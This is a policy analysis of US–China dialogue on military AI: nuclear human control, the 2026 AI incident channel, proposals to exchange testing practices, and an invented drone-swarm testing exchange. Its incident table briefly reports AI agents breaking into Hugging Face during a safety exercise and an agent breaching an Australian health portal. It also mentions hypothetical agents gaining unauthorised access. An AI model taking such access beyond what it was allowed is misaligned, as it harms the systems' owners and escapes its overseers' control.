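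Xiao also called it essential to keep official channels open "even in times of crisis". Beijing did the opposite after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon incident. An American official could quote Xiao when urging Beijing to keep channels open, although she addressed her advice to both countries and didn't mention either case.

### Sun's plan for nuclear weapons

Sun returned to the subject in a May 2026 article, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, and proposed ways to build on the Lima principle of human control over nuclear weapons. He wanted China and the United States to promote the principle at the UN and encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He also suggested extending it to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential".

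He left these systems undefined and said that unofficial talks could begin to define them. Anti-satellite weapons might qualify, because blinding a rival's early-warning satellites could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Long-range conventional missiles might qualify too, and the PLA has many of them. China would give up little unless the definition were broad, in which case it could restrict some of the forces China would rely on most in a war over Taiwan.

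Sun was less ambitious about nuclear command itself. He called a complete ban on AI there "unrealistic" and said both countries should consider AI's possible benefits. He did not explain why a ban was unrealistic, but one reason is that it would forbid routine uses of AI along with software that recommends a launch to the president. Nuclear command depends on thousands of ordinary tasks, and AI can help with many of them, such as filtering noise from a radio signal or predicting when a generator will fail.

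He would instead divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps, from deployment to decision, and look for specific risks at each one. For example, experts might agree that software may plan the maintenance of missile trucks but not rank options for a leader who believes an attack is under way. This would address a weakness of the Lima statement, which covers only the final decision. But experts would need to know what the steps are, and neither government is likely to describe them accurately to its main rival, so the participants would have to work with a generic model.

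The plan is in some tension with Sun's advice in the same article that the two countries should not rush into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation. Six months earlier, he had recommended joint crisis simulations and notice of deployments. He may regard those as distant goals, or he may have been careful in the week of a presidential visit. He sees work among scholars and retired officers as preparation for official talks rather than a substitute for them.

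### Who supports talks about testing?

Kahl made the clearest proposal on testing in the 2025 exchange. He wanted the two militaries to share their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons, along with documents describing the process, but not code. Sun and Xiao did not address this proposal in their replies, though they were responding mainly to Sisson.

Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, called for joint discussions on "AI evaluation and safety testing" and listed confidence-building measures for military AI separately. Her support for talks about testing therefore seems to concern AI in general, such as whether a commercial model could help someone make a pathogen. But one reason she gave for the talks, that governments may mistake a system's failure for hostile intent, also applies to weapons.

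Qi Haotian of Peking University came closer to what an American tester would want. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he wrote that China and the United States might "perhaps even, in the future" share some testing and validation practices and safety information about algorithms. The sharing would be "limited and localized" and meant to reduce serious misjudgements. This could mean comparing how each side checks that a drone turns back when it loses its radio link, without discussing any other part of the drone.

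Qi heavily hedged his support for exchanging military test methods, but no other Chinese participant in the dialogue discussed here supported it as directly. He was more definite about a channel for AI incidents. He thought it should only establish whether an anomaly is real, whether somebody has faked it and whether it is spreading, without trying to settle blame. Each side would quickly send a few facts, including when the incident happened and what that side had done to contain it.

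The two retired colonels put their names to the glossary, but civilian scholars wrote the individual articles in this series, and the colonels have not published proposals of their own in it. The lack of proposals from officers matters because an officer who had run weapons trials could say which test results the PLA might share, something a political scientist can only guess at.

### Other unofficial talks

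The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Swiss organisation that mediates armed conflicts, brought Chinese, American and other experts together for two years to draft a code of conduct on military AI. The participants were academics and former officials, some with backgrounds in intelligence or weapons design. HD wanted them to set aside their governments' public positions and look for limits before AI weapons became too common to restrict (Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*).

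The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* reports that the experts agreed that considering restrictions like those in the draft "could make these systems safer". Someone could agree with that and still reject every restriction. The document doesn't attribute particular restrictions to Chinese participants, so it is evidence that Chinese experts were willing to help draft limits, but not of which limits they wanted.

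CISS and HD also held four rounds of talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS. In one scenario, software that advises naval commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one. The participants traced the danger to faulty training data, people's trust in automated advice and the lack of a common procedure for contacting other countries. They recommended starting with technical problems such as reliability, and then sharing information about vulnerabilities and serious incidents. The Chinese-language report on these talks also recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions somewhat to give humans time to judge, whereas PLA writers mostly want to speed them up.

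### What reached the two governments?

The table compares ideas from unofficial talks with what the governments had publicly done by early December 2026.

| Idea | Unofficial support | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Participants in the Brookings–CISS dialogue | Xi and Biden agreed, November 2024 |
| A channel for AI incidents | Xiao and Qi, 2026 | Xi and Trump agreed to set one up, September 2026 |
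| Classifying AI risks by seriousness | Sun, 2025 and 2026 | Reported as a Chinese topic for the next official session |
| Bringing Russia into the nuclear principle | Sun, May 2026 | Missing from the declaration by Xi, Trump and Putin, November 2026 |
| Reducing cyber threats to nuclear command | Chinese and American experts, 2021 | No agreement |
| Targets that are off limits to AI weapons | Discussed in the first three Brookings–CISS rounds | No agreement |
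| Sharing military test practices | Qi, 2026 | No agreement |

The nuclear principle is the idea most likely to have passed from the experts to the presidents. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on its importance among the dialogue's achievements. But American officials were pressing Beijing for the same commitment in 2024, and the two governments had discussed AI in Geneva. That summary doesn't include the date of the experts' agreement, so it is hard to tell whether they gave officials the idea or only agreed with it.

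The same problem affects the other apparent successes. Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way to report incidents, so the idea did not need to reach Beijing through Chinese scholars. Grading systems by risk was already part of China's official message at the 2024 Seoul summit, and Sun may have taken the idea from there. In February 2026, according to CISS, the dialogue discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Three months later Bessent made preventing such misuse the first aim of official talks, but by then many people were worried about it.

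In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a joint report on cyberattacks and nuclear command. Conventional and nuclear forces may share computers and satellites, so if American hackers broke into a Chinese network to disrupt conventional missiles, Beijing might think they were preparing to disable its nuclear forces. Jiang (2026) writes that experts in unofficial talks called for attention to this risk, but that US–China policy did not reflect their points. Four years after the report, Kahl was still proposing that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

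The ideas with official counterparts are general principles, or arrangements that let each government decide what to disclose. Most of those without counterparts would either restrict what the armed forces may attack or reveal how they test their systems. The participants know their influence is limited. Qi claims that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but also wants to overcome the bureaucratic barriers that keep the talks' findings out of military decisions. The report on the China–Europe talks recommends inviting officials as observers, which suggests that officials had not been attending regularly.

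CISS has access to the government through its research for several ministries, including the foreign ministry, and can presumably pass on what it hears from Americans. But working for official clients also gives it reason not to stray too far from their views. If Sun proposes something that Beijing has not adopted, officials probably find the idea tolerable, but they may not support it.

### Do they say what foreigners like to hear?

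A sceptic would say that Chinese participants have an incentive to sound cooperative, because they want invitations to more meetings and Beijing benefits when Americans believe that China takes AI safety seriously. CISS may also choose people who enjoy talking to foreigners, in which case the record would leave out hardliners at PLA institutes.

The best reply is to look at what Chinese experts tell other Chinese. CISS published the 2024 glossary in both Chinese and English, and Li defined "loss of control" in both languages. The advice to slow down AI-assisted decisions also appeared in Chinese. Jiang Tianjiao described the neglected warnings about cyberattacks to an international audience. A year earlier, Jiang and Ding Yi had written the Chinese journal article described above, which was much harsher about Washington but still backed cooperation with it on military AI.

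Participants also raise points that Americans would rather not hear. Sun rejects a full ban on AI in nuclear command and warns against rushing into military talks. Xiao objects to American export controls and to talk of an AI race. People who only wanted to please their hosts would have left these points out, though the Chinese government would not object to any of them.

This reply answers the charge of insincerity fairly well, but not the worry about who gets invited, because scholars who favour dialogue can be sincere and still be unrepresentative. An article in a PLA journal arguing that Chinese and American testers should compare methods would be better evidence, but the studies of PLA writing described earlier found none.

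## Which forms of exchange would China accept?

China and the United States have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. China has made no comparable commitment on testing, for which the clearest Chinese support comes from scholars. Chinese officials and experts seem most willing to discuss what the two governments should do after an AI system fails. They are much more guarded about how China's systems work and how often those systems fail.

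### Eight forms, from statements to inspections

The table lists possible forms of exchange from least to most demanding. Its ranks for Chinese sources run from 1 (the leadership) to 6 (*Global Times* commentary), as described at the start.

| Form | Strongest Chinese signal | Who gave it, and when | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi, with Biden, November 2024 | 1 |
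| Shared vocabulary | Countries can "seek consensus" on what to call AI | Foreign ministry spokesperson, September 2026 | 3 |
| Incident notification | Agreement to set up the AI incident channel | Xi, with Trump, September 2026 | 1 |
| Descriptions of testing practice | Support for exchanging "good practices and lessons learnt" on military AI, without specifying test methods | The government, endorsing the Hague summit text, February 2023 | 2 |
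| Joint exercises on scenarios | Support for a "scenario workshop" and similar exchanges on acceptable autonomous weapons | The government's working paper, 2022 | 2 |
| Exchange of test data | No offer in the policy papers of 2021–2025 | – | – |
| Joint testing | No offer in the policy papers of 2021–2025 | – | – |
| Inspection | No offer in the policy papers of 2021–2025; China also declined the 2026 summit text, which suggested voluntary visits to facilities | – | – |

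The blanks in the last three rows do not mean that China refused these forms of exchange. A Chinese official or scholar may have raised one of them elsewhere, and Washington may never have asked for them.

China does not always give less official support to more demanding forms of exchange. It has gone further in supporting incident notification than vocabulary, and it has named scenario workshops but not test descriptions. Workshops may be easier to accept because they can use an invented drone, whereas a test description has to be about real practice.

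In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS proposed "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In a parallel exercise, each country could work through the same scenario at home and then compare conclusions, so neither would have to reveal how its officers deliberate or whom they call first. The clearest support from a Chinese expert for exchanges on military testing is still Qi Haotian's hedged remark that the two countries might share some practices in the future.

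### What did the two governments agree about incidents?

The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. In that sentence, the governments agreed only to set up the channel and did not promise to report anything, though the article's headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

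The White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", a looser term. China has not published a definition either, though its reported topics for the next session included which incidents to report and how fast.

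American specialists have suggested what might trigger a warning. VOA collected three answers:

- Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
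- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

These are predictions, not agreed terms. The next table applies them to three reported events and one invented one.

| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access in either country | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
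| Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No, since Australia is a third country | Unclear | Yes, if it happened during research |
| A false report written with AI sends American forces towards a Chinese ship | No | No, because the Americans found the error in time | No |
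| Invented: a navy's patrol drone loses contact and sinks a fishing boat | No | Yes | No |

The military cases fit worst because the three specialists were mostly thinking about companies' software. Only Chan's test covers the drone, and only after it has done damage.

### The Chinese ship

Such a channel could miss an incident like the one involving the Chinese ship. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to intercept the ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the result. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*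 took this account from CNN, whose sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

An incident channel would not have prevented the operation. A government can only warn others about a failure it knows of, and the Americans, who believed the report, did not know their software had failed. In this case, checking the report against the original intelligence was the more useful safeguard.

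The channel might have helped if American troops had boarded the ship, by letting Washington tell Beijing quickly that it had acted on a false report. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe such an explanation if the two sides had already agreed what evidence should come with it, such as the time of the error and the steps taken to contain it. Qi Haotian's proposed channel would exchange facts of this kind.

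### Who would answer, and for which incidents?

Neither government has named an office to run the channel. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) noted that the White House document left out how the channel would operate and which agencies would manage it. According to Global Times, China's commerce ministry described the channel alongside the dialogue led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Their staffs may therefore at least arrange it, but the two officials can't be constantly available to answer calls themselves.

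Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably dedicated technical staff, who he suggested could work in AI safety institutes or new regulators. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American port's computers, the company would have to notice, tell a Chinese regulator and provide enough detail for officials to judge how serious the problem was. An official would then have to find an American counterpart who knew whom to warn at the port. If each of these four steps took three hours, the warning would arrive half a day late, however fast the line between the governments was.

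Neither government has said whether the channel covers military incidents. The wording doesn't exclude them, since a targeting program is AI and its failure could be an incident. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists the channel and faster work on military crisis communications as separate results of the summit, and China's own list does the same. Bessent's examples of threats were uncontrollable agents and non-state groups. Most likely, the two governments designed the channel for civilian AI and would handle a naval accident through military lines.

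This division could delay or confuse communication in a crisis. If a drone strays because hackers corrupted its navigation software, the failure is both a cyber incident and a military one. Officials might lose an hour deciding which line to use, or send different accounts through both. Sisson told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command. The governments could write such a rule before settling other questions, because it would specify who must be told without requiring either side to describe its nuclear systems.

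### What has happened to the channel since September?

There is little public sign of progress. On 3 October, a week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) has him saying that they "are establishing" it. No one has confirmed that the November round took place, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced a contact point, a threshold or a test message.

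Both governments may also have wanted modest results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States could therefore be responsible for some of the delay.

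The channel also needs to outlast the officials who set it up. The 2024 Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If the new line depends on He Lifeng and Bessent knowing each other, it could end when either leaves office. A duty office with written instructions would be easier to hand over, though less impressive at a summit.

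### Has China agreed to exchange test methods?

China has not publicly agreed to exchange testing practices with the United States. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release. According to The Straits Times, he said the two sides had agreed on the incident channel, but only that he expected the exchange on testing. This difference in wording probably matters, because the remarks were prepared.

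Chinese officials have described the dialogue more generally. The State Council and the commerce ministry both spoke of exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. According to the Chinese account of his September talks with Trump, Xi also spoke of jointly preventing "misuse and abuse" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). An exchange on testing would fit all these statements, but no report of them mentions one.

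The nearest official hint came in an interview before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said the two countries should have a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". The brake metaphor implies testing before use, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* does not report Xie saying that the two countries should show each other how they check. His remark shows that the idea is welcome in Beijing, but it does not commit any ministry to it.

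Two scholars were more direct that month. Xiao proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported a mutual exchange of methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Her support was conditional, because China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Cai would therefore accept comparing Chinese and American tests, but not having China fill in an American checklist.

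Bessent almost certainly meant civilian models. He used the word "release", which describes companies offering models to customers rather than armed forces putting weapons into service, and he was speaking about a dialogue whose stated aims include keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups. Xiao and Cai were writing mainly about AI in general. No Chinese official is on record as saying that an exchange on model testing would cover PLA systems.

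An exchange on civilian models would still have some military value. For example, American and Chinese testers could each explain how they check whether a model invents facts when its sources conflict. The same weakness might affect a chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses to read a ship's manifest. The testers could not learn from the exchange whether the analyst's supervisor checks the chatbot's answer before sending aircraft, which is a matter of military procedure.

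### Liu Chong's proposal

Liu Chong of CICIR, the think tank affiliated with China's civilian intelligence service, has proposed that China and the United States agree on common terms for AI risks and on levels of response, without sharing model parameters or core technology. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Neither country would hand over those of its best systems, because anyone who has them and the model's design can run a copy.

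The idea resembles the way meteorologists grade hurricanes. Forecasters in two countries can agree on what a category 4 storm is and when to evacuate a town without giving each other their forecasting software. An illustrative scale for AI, not taken from Liu, might have three levels:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks a company's rules but stays inside its own computers | Each government keeps a record |
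| 2 | An agent breaks into computers in the other country | Technical staff make contact within six hours |
| 3 | An AI failure affects nuclear command or might look like an attack | Leaders' offices make contact at once |

The two sides have no shared idea of when to use the incident channel, and such a scale would give them one. It would also keep officials from arguing about definitions during an emergency. The two sides would first have to agree on terms such as "loss of control", which Chinese and American experts define differently.

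Liu's proposal matters partly because he works at CICIR, which is closer to the security services than a university is. His support for common response levels suggests that the idea is tolerable to people whose job is to protect secrets. But he is an individual expert, at rank 5, and his institute does not speak for the PLA.

Shen Yi of Fudan University took a similar position after the ship incident. He told Global Times that cooperation need not involve core algorithms, military models or sensitive data, and that the priority should be to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. Liu and Shen both leave the technology itself out of the exchange and put the response to failure first. A description of how a military tests a weapon doesn't fit clearly into either category. It isn't an algorithm or a set of data, but it concerns what happens before a failure, and an enemy could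 learn from it. China's experts have left the question of sharing such descriptions more open than its officials have.

### An illustrative case: drones that lose contact

The following proposal is invented. An American official suggests that both militaries describe, in about two pages and without data, how they test a drone swarm for lost communications. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves. Jamming, distance or a broken antenna can cut the swarm off from its operators, or the drones from one another. Each side would answer four questions:

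1. Do testers cut all the links at once, or also one at a time?
2. Do they decide in advance what the swarm should do, and write it down?
3. If one drone does something else, does the whole swarm fail?
4. Do they repeat the test after a software update, and who can approve a swarm that has failed?

The PLA could answer these questions without naming a drone, a radio frequency or a failure rate. It could not safely answer the obvious next question, about what the swarm does when it loses contact. Behaviour that makes the drones safer in peacetime may also make them easier for an enemy to exploit in war. If the PLA disclosed that its drones turn for home after two minutes of silence, the US Navy would know that it could send them away by jamming them for two minutes.

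The proposal also creates a political problem for Beijing. China's 2022 working paper says that an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time. If the PLA tests whether an armed swarm can finish an attack after losing contact, it is evidently not interpreting that rule strictly. China has avoided saying publicly how strictly it interprets the rule, and a frank description of such tests could reveal this. The proposal would therefore be easier to accept if it began with unarmed patrol drones, which can cause a crisis by straying but raise no question about unsupervised attacks.

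Both countries would gain something from exchanging descriptions of testing, but the exchange could also make some encounters more dangerous. Suppose that swarms make 10,000 flights near a rival's ships, that one flight is a real attack, and that poorly tested swarms stray towards a ship 100 times. A captain who sees a swarm approaching can be about 99% sure that it is lost. Better testing might cut the strays to one. There would be far fewer frightening encounters, but an approaching swarm would be as likely to be attacking as lost, so a captain who trusted the other side's tests would be readier to shoot. This is a reason to combine descriptions of testing with quick notification, so that a government can tell the captain's superiors when one of its swarms is lost.

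### Which conditions would matter?

The table applies five conditions to the invented proposal.

| Condition | Acceptance more likely | Acceptance less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Each side uses its own words, such as China's "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The exchange is part of the American Political Declaration |
| Forum | A closed meeting of the two countries, after an unofficial rehearsal | A public session with dozens of governments |
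| Delegation | A small group of PLA and Pentagon testers, under the existing AI dialogue | A high-profile visit by a senior Pentagon official |
| Secrecy | Unarmed drones, methods only, and both papers handed over at the same time | Armed swarms, pass marks or failure rates |
| Timing | The Taiwan arms package is on hold and the presidents have more meetings planned | Washington has just approved the package |

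**The label** is probably the easiest condition to meet. After Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but China kept "AI" in its own text. The two governments could also use different names for an exchange on testing. Cai's condition about American frameworks would matter more than the label. An American official could meet it by letting Chinese testers write two of the four questions.

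**The forum** may be a point of disagreement between China and the United States. Beijing might like to report the general results to the UN, but Kratsios's objection to global governance suggests that Washington would not. A private exchange would avoid this dispute and let the PLA answer without setting a precedent for requests from other countries.

**The delegation** is harder, because military testers would have to join the trade officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have treated the 2024 AI talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had climate talks. If China still sees AI talks this way, it may hesitate to add officers, because a dispute over drones could then damage talks it values for other reasons. A separate working group would limit that risk.

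The risk to **secrecy** depends mostly on how narrow the questions are. If both sides handed over their papers at once, neither would have to fear answering first and receiving nothing. Neither could check whether the other had described its practice truthfully, so the exchange would build understanding more than trust. An obviously false answer could do harm. If the PLA claimed to repeat every test after every update, and American intelligence knew that it did not, the Pentagon would trust later Chinese warnings less.

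**Timing** depends more on Taiwan than on chips. In November China threatened countermeasures over the new American chip rule, but days later it still promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China has been much quicker to interrupt military contacts over Taiwan. It might therefore accept the proposal while the $14 billion arms package is on hold, then withdraw if Trump approves the sale. A single exchange of papers would suit this period better than a two-year programme because both sides could finish it before the next dispute.

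China would almost certainly decline if all five conditions were unfavourable. Even if all five were favourable, it might prefer to let retired officers and scholars write the first descriptions, as they did with the glossary of AI terms. Americans would learn less about PLA practice from those descriptions, but they would find out whether the questions were acceptable in Beijing.

The United States could start an exchange without waiting for an agreement. The Pentagon already publishes a good deal about its testing, so it could give the PLA a two-page description of how it tests for lost communications and ask for comments rather than a similar paper in return. Chinese testers could then criticise the American method, for example by asking why the test never jams the satellite link, without having to describe their own.
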